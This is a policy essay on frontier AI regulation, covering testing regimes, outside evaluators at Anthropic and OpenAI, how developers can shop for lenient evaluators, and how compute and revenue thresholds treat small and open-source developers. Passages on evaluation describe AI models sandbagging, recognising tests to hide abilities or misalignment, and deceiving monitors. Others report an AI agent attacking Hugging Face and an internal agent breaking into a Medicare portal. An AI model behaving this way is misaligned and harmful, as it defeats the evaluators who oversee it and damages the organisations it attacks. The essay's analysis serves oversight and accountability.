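The argument for better defences is convincing and compatible with testing. Defenders need to know what is coming, and a range result shows them this without restricting anyone's access. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results. Developers would pay for most of the testing, while governments and infrastructure companies would pay for most of the defences, so testing and defences compete less for money than the essay suggests. Even a six-month delay can help if defenders use it to repair software.

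The argument for relying on resilience is stronger against blocking models than against testing them. A government that kept a model off the market for two years while equally capable open models spread would impose real costs and gain little safety. But resilience can't replace testing for every danger, because a country might need months to produce a vaccine, even though a company can patch its software in days.

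### Relying on lawsuits

Governments could instead make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Larkspur would then have a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions itself. Officials wouldn't have to know which tests work, which is an advantage while testing methods are changing so quickly.

The biggest weakness of liability, as in the pandemic example, is that a company worth $40 billion can't pay $10 trillion in damages, so even perfect courts would leave it with too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help, but no insurer could cover the whole loss, and one that covered part of it would probably ask for test results before setting a price.

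Victims also have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face learned whose agent had attacked it only five days after announcing the breach, and Australia didn't know about the Medicare breach for 83 days. It might be impossible to prove that a pandemic wouldn't have happened without a particular model's advice. Lawsuits would work best alongside testing, because a developer that ignored a bad test result would find it harder to defend itself in court.

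### Are the risks too speculative?

The a16z podcast blames much of the push for regulation on chief executives and activists who frightened politicians with talk of human extinction. That complaint was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because the cyber results are measurements and the July attack damaged a company that had nothing to do with the test.

The objection that the risks are unproven still has some force for pandemics and loss of control on a catastrophic scale, which no model has caused. But a government can't wait for proof if the proof would be the catastrophe itself. Uncertainty is a reason to require tests, because they could reduce it. It is also a reason not to write detailed rules about dangers that nobody has measured. The objection is therefore much stronger against permanent restrictions than against required testing.

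### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration depends on having measurable safety standards as well as an inspector. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with a published requirement. Regulators also have a rough limit on catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems, about one in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of either standard. Anthropic itself writes that the science of evaluation can't yet provide "dispositive answers" about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

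Passing a test before release is also weaker evidence of later safety for a model than for an aircraft. Customers can make a model more capable by connecting it to new tools, and people will deliberately try to defeat its safeguards.

Writing standards too early could make this worse. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations when it revised its policy in February 2026. In April the company announced Mythos, whose hacking ability has dominated the debate since. A legislature that had copied the February policy into law would have left out the danger that most worried governments two months later.

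But aviation standards started out much simpler than they are today. The United States began certifying aircraft in 1927 and made its requirements stricter as investigators learned from crashes. Learning from actual pandemics would be too dangerous, but regulators can learn from near misses such as the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot". For now, a law could sensibly require developers to run tests, show outsiders the methods and results, and let investigators examine accidents. It should set fixed pass marks only once testers can show that a score predicts real harm, which will probably happen sooner for cyberattacks than for biology.

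## What can outside evaluators and public reports reveal?

Until tests have reliable pass marks, someone has to judge what the results mean. An outside evaluator doesn't share the developer's interest in a good result, but it knows only what the developer reveals, and the public usually learns less. Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how much evaluators can find out. The evaluation group METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company.

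### How an evaluator judges a catastrophic risk

An evaluator starts with a threat scenario, because the question "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. For Larkspur 5, one scenario might be an untrained person who tries to make and spread a known virus. The evaluator breaks this into steps, such as getting the materials, growing the virus and fixing failed experiments, and works out where novices usually fail. A model that helps only with steps novices already manage adds little risk.

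Next, the evaluator measures what the model can do at its best. Testers turn off its refusals, give it good tools and plenty of time, and may fine-tune it on similar tasks. They also let it try repeatedly. If the model solves a task in 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, so a low score on a single try doesn't rule out a serious ability. Testers also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

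The evaluator then turns the safeguards back on and tries to defeat them. In the earlier example, hired testers got past Larkspur's biology filters in 2 of 500 attempts. At that rate, someone who could make 500 attempts would have about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If Larkspur banned accounts after five suspicious requests, a person with one account would have only a 2% chance. The evaluator therefore has to test the bans as well as the filters, including how easily a banned user can open a new account.

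Finally, the evaluator estimates the remaining risk. For this scenario, the extra yearly risk from the model is roughly

A × b × (s₁ − s₀)

where A is the number of people who seriously try each year, b the share of them who get past the safeguards, s₁ their chance of success with the model's help and s₀ their chance without it. With 50 people, a 10% share, and chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the result is 0.0045, or about 1 in 220 a year. Tests can help estimate b and, less reliably, the difference between s₁ and s₀. They provide almost no information about A, and an evaluator who thinks that five people would try, not fifty, will get a tenth of the risk. Two competent evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Larkspur should sell the model.

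Loss of control needs a different kind of argument, because the model may be trying to fool the testers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models probably can't do much harm covertly, that they probably don't have severe hidden misalignment (goals or behaviour that their developer didn't intend), and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from many kinds of misalignment. An evaluator has to examine each claim and whether one mistake could undermine several of them. For example, a model that could recognise tests might hide both its abilities and its misalignment.

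### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reviewed the misalignment section of that report in October 2026. Its reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, without changing its conclusions.

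METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. The reviewers based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, its developer will need a different argument that a more capable successor is safe.

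The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful member of the public could therefore have agreed with METR about the overall risk but put too much trust in the monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

Outside evaluators can catch some errors just by reading a developer's documents carefully. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

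To answer other questions, evaluators need to work inside the company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

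This work also informed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is useful because a warning threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare.

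Anthropic still controlled what METR could study. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A company can do this when it invites an evaluator in voluntarily. A law could instead list the records an evaluator is entitled to see.

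### Access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

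METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already set a partial precedent. For that report, four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and each company approved what non-public information METR could publish.

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

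| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company's models and safety practices | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
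| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second project on monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a few models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

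OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. If Transluce found that an unreleased model often deceived its monitors, it would send its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public would have to wait.

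NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't find the logs, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

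OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That description seems fair, since a team whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers can make the models safer without telling the public much about them.

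Still, OpenAI's approach has an advantage, because four groups with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot than one group with broad access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but on more limited terms than METR's. A law could combine the two approaches by giving several evaluators broad access to different parts of the company.

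### Models that recognise tests, and other limits

Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models often consider whether they are being tested, and Anthropic lists test recognition among the limitations of its August report.

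Embedded evaluators can partly overcome the problem of models recognising tests. They can examine records of a model's real work inside the company, read its reasoning, and compare its behaviour in obvious and realistic tests. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour. Test recognition matters more for loss of control than for biology or hacking, where a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

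There are also few qualified evaluators. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom test models. METR's eleven-week study took roughly 27 person-weeks and covered one of the four main risks. If a law like the Massachusetts proposal covered eight developers, and each needed three evaluations a year of all four risks at that depth, the work would occupy about 55 people full time. Later evaluations might go faster, and shallower ones certainly would, but requiring companies to hire evaluators would not by itself produce enough qualified people.

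Google and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, have both objected to the lack of agreed evaluation methods. The objection is strongest when a law attaches penalties to an evaluator's overall judgement, because a company could lose sales after one evaluator called a risk "moderate" when another would have called it "low". It is a weaker argument against requiring any evaluation at all. Evaluators can publish their methods, repeat one another's tests and learn which results hold up, but they need access to do so. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

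### How a developer could shop for a lenient evaluator

A developer can get a favourable result by choosing among honest evaluators. Suppose Larkspur asks three firms how each would assess biological risk. From their methods and past reports, it can tell that they would probably estimate the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 200, 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000. Each estimate would be honest, but Larkspur hires the third firm, and the public never learns what the other two would have estimated.

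Over time, evaluators who publish harsh reports lose clients, so those who want to stay in business learn to choose easier tests, accept narrow access or write "low to moderate" when they mean "moderate". Larkspur can also shop for a milder report without changing evaluators, by offering its usual one a narrower project next year.

Refusing payment removes only some of this pressure. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models. Gyges argues that METR still isn't independent, because that use is worth a lot of money, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and part of its funding traces back to investors in Anthropic. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time. Gyges thinks this makes Amodei's comparison with government supervisors in banks absurd.

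The point about authority is hard to dispute, since a bank can't expel its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. Bot Mutiny reported that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic. METR has reported a counting error, called a central argument inadequate and questioned whether a warning threshold had already been crossed, none of which helps Anthropic. It has also agreed each time that the overall risk was low. The risk may really have been low, but an outsider can't easily rule out that METR's dependence on Anthropic influenced its judgement, so even an honest evaluator needs rules that let outsiders see whether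 it is independent.

### What auditors in Gujarat did when factories stopped choosing them

The best evidence on such rules comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

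The researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many auditors reported figures just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

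Much of the reasoning applies to AI. Random assignment would prevent Larkspur from choosing the firm with the lowest estimate, and an evaluator paid from a central fund wouldn't lose Larkspur's business by giving bad news. Every large developer could pay into the fund in proportion to its revenue. At an illustrative rate of 0.05%, Larkspur would owe $1 million a year and a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $25 million. The fund could also buy computing time, removing the need for free tokens. Anthropic's framework and the Massachusetts proposal both mention pooled funding, but neither would require it from the start.

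The repeat measurements would be harder to copy for AI. A technician can put another probe in the same chimney, but nobody can measure the true chance that a model will help cause a pandemic. The licensing rules in the FRONTIER Act have the same difficulty, because they rely partly on discovering an evaluator's mistakes later. The experiment also made all its changes at once, so its main comparison can't show how well random assignment and central payment would have worked without repeat measurements.

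Some checks are still possible. A second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests, or try to get past filters that the evaluator had called strong. An agency could also plant a hidden flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it. This would measure their skill at finding problems, but not the accuracy of their overall risk estimates.

Random assignment also works better with many auditors than with a handful. If few are available, a lottery could assign a pathogen expert to evaluate cyberattacks, which would be worse than letting Larkspur choose a qualified firm. For now, an agency could approve the few groups qualified to evaluate each risk and choose among them at random, excluding any with a conflict of interest. It would also have to guarantee them access, because an independent evaluator can't do much if the company decides which records to show.

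The Gujarat plants had a regulator that could punish serious violations, so they had a reason to respond to honest readings. The Massachusetts proposal wouldn't let the state halt a model because of an evaluator's findings. More honest evaluations there would inform the public, but they might change a developer's behaviour less.

### What a redacted report still adds

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this confidential information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe the kinds of evidence that were missing and explain whether its findings depended on them. But readers can't check the estimate of "about twice as fast", so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

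Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a better training method could speed up the competition that Amodei wants to slow. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell how much it served each purpose. A regulator with the full version could tell. The FRONTIER Act would give officials that version, but the Illinois law would not. Giving a few cleared officials the full text would take little effort and would make unnecessary redactions riskier for the company.

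Even a heavily redacted report records what a company claimed at a particular time, and an evaluator with the private version can check whether the public wording was fair. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR used its figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A ban on false statements probably wouldn't have covered the original wording, since 1.97 is less than two.

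## Would small and open-source developers be covered?

The US texts requiring evaluations and reports would apply to almost no small developers today, because few could afford to train a large enough model. The harder cases are open-weight start-ups that have raised a lot of money, and teams that fine-tune someone else's very large model.

### The thresholds

Most of the texts combine a compute threshold with a financial test. In the table, "basic duties" means providing a short factual report with each new model and giving notice of critical safety incidents.

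| Text | Training compute | Money test | Developers below the money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, per year | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Basic duties |
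| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Basic duties |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California | Basic duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Basic duties |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (not law) | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Basic duties |
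| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None | All duties, whatever the revenue |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the state definitions are nearly identical. The Massachusetts figures come from *Senate No. 3178*, the committee text that senators amended to add the evaluation requirement.

Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that meet both its compute test and its financial test, though some press reports wrongly present the two as alternatives. If either were enough, the framework would apply to a non-profit that trained one big model and earned nothing from it. Anthropic would adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation. The state laws don't adjust theirs, so their revenue tests will gradually cover smaller companies.

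The state laws count all of a company's revenue, while Anthropic counts only revenue from AI. The state laws also add the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. If Larkspur bought a three-person laboratory that had trained a frontier model, the laboratory would immediately count as large. A minority investor normally wouldn't be an affiliate, so a start-up doesn't count as large just because a rich company owns 10% of it. The US House of Representatives bill describes affiliates as entities linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a laboratory that a large company owns directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

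### How much computing a model takes

The rule of thumb from the first section, C ≈ 6 × N × D, shows roughly where a model falls. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make its guess (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For three models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimates are:

- 8 billion parameters: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
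- 70 billion parameters: 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The smallest model's training compute is less than 1% of the 10^26-operation threshold in the US laws. The middle model is also below the European threshold, and the largest is well above it but reaches only 36% of the US threshold.

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations, so the three training runs would cost about $1 million, $9 million and $50 million. Reaching 10^26 would cost about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Few volunteer groups could afford that, but a start-up that has raised $1 billion could.

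The same estimate works for real open-weight models whose developers have published the necessary figures.

| Developer and model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience, BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Ai2, OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Arcee AI, Trinity-Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
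| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek, V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Swiss public consortium, Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Only Meta's model exceeds the European threshold, and none comes close to the American one. The estimates leave out later training, and several of these developers have since released stronger models, so the estimates don't show for certain how the laws would treat each company today.

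A model's total parameter count can be a misleading guide to its training compute. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion. If it used 50 billion per token, Amazon would have needed to train it on 33 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 333 trillion to reach 10^26, unless reinforcement learning added a great deal of compute. Amazon meets every financial threshold, so Ergo's status depends only on compute. An open-weight model can therefore come from one of the world's largest companies, compete with the best closed models on some tasks, and still fall outside every US law on frontier developers.

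### Four developers

Consider four developers that release their models openly:

- A volunteer team with no revenue trains the 8-billion-parameter model above.
- A private university trains the 70-billion-parameter model. It takes in $3 billion a year, mostly from tuition and its hospital, and nothing from AI.
- Juniper, a start-up that has raised $1.5 billion, trains the 405-billion-parameter model. Over three years it has earned $60 million and spent $1.1 billion on AI, but never more than $600 million in one year.
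- A giant with $100 billion in yearly revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Text | Volunteers | University | Juniper | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Outside | Outside | Outside | All duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside | Outside | Outside | Very large |
| California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts | Outside | Outside | Outside | Large |
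| EU AI Act | Copyright and training-data duties | Copyright and training-data duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |

The US proposals would therefore not force volunteers and universities to hire evaluators for the models they train now, contrary to what some critics say. The results would change if all four developers trained models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The volunteers would have basic duties under every US text except Anthropic's framework, which would still not apply to them. The university's duties would depend on its location. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York exempts academic institutions but California doesn't. New York's exemption covers academic research at accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", so a university in Boston whose model people used in New York might not qualify.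 In California, the university's tuition and hospital fees would make it a large frontier developer, with the same duties as the giant. Counting only AI revenue, as Anthropic's framework does, would avoid this odd result.

Juniper could realistically afford such a model, which would cost about $280 million. The states would give it only basic duties, because it earns an average of $20 million a year. But the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer and require a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. Thinking Machines Lab, a real open-weight start-up that raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025, could end up in this position.

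The FRONTIER Act's revenue test could leave companies that give their models away with only basic duties, even if they spend heavily. Juniper, for example, would drop back to basic duties if it had earned $45 million over three years instead of $60 million, however much it spent. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, notes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and so avoid the "very large" tier. It would also avoid the "large" tier, which requires revenue too. Revenue indicates whether a company can pay for an audit out of sales, but spending is probably a better guide to how powerful its models are, and a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can also afford an evaluator.

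The tests also use different dates. California and New York look at the previous calendar year, so if Juniper's sales jumped to $2 billion during 2027, it would not become a large developer there until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act recalculates on the first day of every month.

### Basic duties without a size floor

Anyone who trains a frontier model has some duties in all four states and under the FRONTIER Act. Even volunteers without a company can be covered, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A team becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, even if the run later fails.

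A group with little money can still use a lot of computing power. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and governments are building more shared machines for researchers. New York exempts its own Empire AI consortium, but volunteers using donated chips elsewhere would not get that exemption.

The basic report is hardly a serious obstacle, because open developers usually publish most of the information on the download page already, and a system card containing the required facts is enough. California's legislature also cut the requirements for small developers before the final vote. According to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

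Reporting incidents is more demanding, because a volunteer team might have nobody on duty when New York's 72-hour deadline starts. But under both New York's law and the Massachusetts proposal, the civil penalties for missing reports apply only to large developers. The attorney general couldn't use those provisions to fine a small developer that missed a report, though it would still be breaking the law, which could worry its donors or host university.

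Small frontier developers have other obligations. In New York and Massachusetts, they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Massachusetts would also forbid them to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and would let those employees sue. Neither rule requires a compliance department, and a developer's small size seems a poor reason to let it lie about a dangerous model.

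### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many small teams will never train a frontier model but may fine-tune one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies in New York are not frontier developers if they only use, license or host others' models or build applications on them. That list does not include fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights.

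The problem comes from how the laws count compute. New York, Massachusetts and the FRONTIER Act add the original training run to any later fine-tuning. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* reports that California counts fine-tuning too. Suppose a three-person team downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of legal documents. If the model uses 405 billion parameters per token, the fine-tuning takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/400,000 of the threshold. The resulting model is still a frontier model because the count includes the original run.

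But the team probably isn't a frontier developer in New York or Massachusetts. Both states' definitions require that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, and somebody else used nearly all of that compute. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, but it doesn't clearly require the entity to have used all of that compute itself. The most natural reading still excludes the team, but a cautious lawyer might advise it to publish the basic report anyway, so Congress should clarify the definition.

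The stricter state wording creates a different problem. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and Juniper adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The new model used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, so it counts as a frontier model. But the first company never trained a frontier model, and Juniper used only a fifth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The natural reading is that neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on the model. This gap will matter more as developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

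European rules use a proportion instead. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original run. The three-person team would be far below that. Juniper would not become the provider either, because its addition is 22% of the original, but it would if it added 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Hobbyists can easily stay under the limit, but the more compute the original model took, the more someone can add without becoming responsible.

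New York's original RAISE Act also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the act included distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. At the rental price above, that buys 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 4% of today's threshold. The original act still wouldn't have applied to most small teams, because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The final version drops the distillation rule, so a cheap model distilled from a frontier model no longer counts.

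### Europe's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table with an exemption for open-source models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. An open-source developer doesn't have to if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

The exemption has important limits:

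- It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so Juniper would have the same duties as a closed developer.
- The licence must let people freely use, change and share the model. DeepSeek's MIT licence does. Kimi K3's probably doesn't, because larger companies that sell access need a separate agreement.
- The developer generally can't charge for access to the model.
- Open developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

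The volunteers and the university would probably still have the copyright and training-data duties. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a language model is general-purpose, and even the volunteers' model used seven times that. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a university that invites everyone to use its model may not qualify.

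The exemption therefore saves small developers some paperwork but does not help a start-up like Juniper. A company can cross the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold with about $14 million in chip rental, and the Act has no revenue test for systemic risk. This makes Europe's threshold by far the most demanding for small developers.

The European threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A developer above it must notify the Commission but can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In doing so, the Commission can consider the model's size, data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to dangerous models that the threshold misses.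 This discretion makes the law harder to predict, but it lets regulators act on a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Thresholds that drift

A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models as algorithms improve. It can also start to cover smaller teams it was never meant for, because cheaper chips let them afford more compute.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 6.7 × 10^25 next year, below the American threshold, and 7.4 × 10^24 after three years, below the European and Anthropic thresholds too. If computing also became 30% cheaper each year, the cost of 10^26 FLOP would fall from $140 million to about $24 million in five years. A university consortium might then exceed the American threshold with a model that was no longer among the most capable.

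The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold, which would release developers whose models had become ordinary, but not lower it. Yet the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithms into account. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could help someone start a pandemic, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover it, despite that instruction. King argues that Congress should at least let the threshold move in both directions.

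An advantage of a threshold that can only rise is that a start-up planning a training run can be sure a new administration won't bring it under the law without a vote in Congress. But a lower compute threshold by itself would do little harm to most small teams, because the money tests would still keep them out of the tiers that require audits and outside assessments.

State officials have even less power. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced this with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first are due by 1 January 2027 and can include criteria based on what models can do. Under the Massachusetts Senate's text, the attorney general would also only make recommendations, starting by January 2028. These would have to consider the views of open-source developers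 and whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds a year, and a legislature took two years to act on such advice, its threshold would by then be nine times too high.

Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't subject a dangerous model to the strictest rules if its developer had little money. If a 20-person company with little revenue found a cheap way to train a model as capable as Mythos, the state laws would impose at most the basic duties, and Anthropic's framework would impose none. The money tests spare small developers expensive duties on the assumption that they won't build the most dangerous models. That assumption is reasonable while a frontier training run costs over $100 million, but it will become less so as the cost falls.

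## What does compliance cost, and do smaller firms pay proportionally more?

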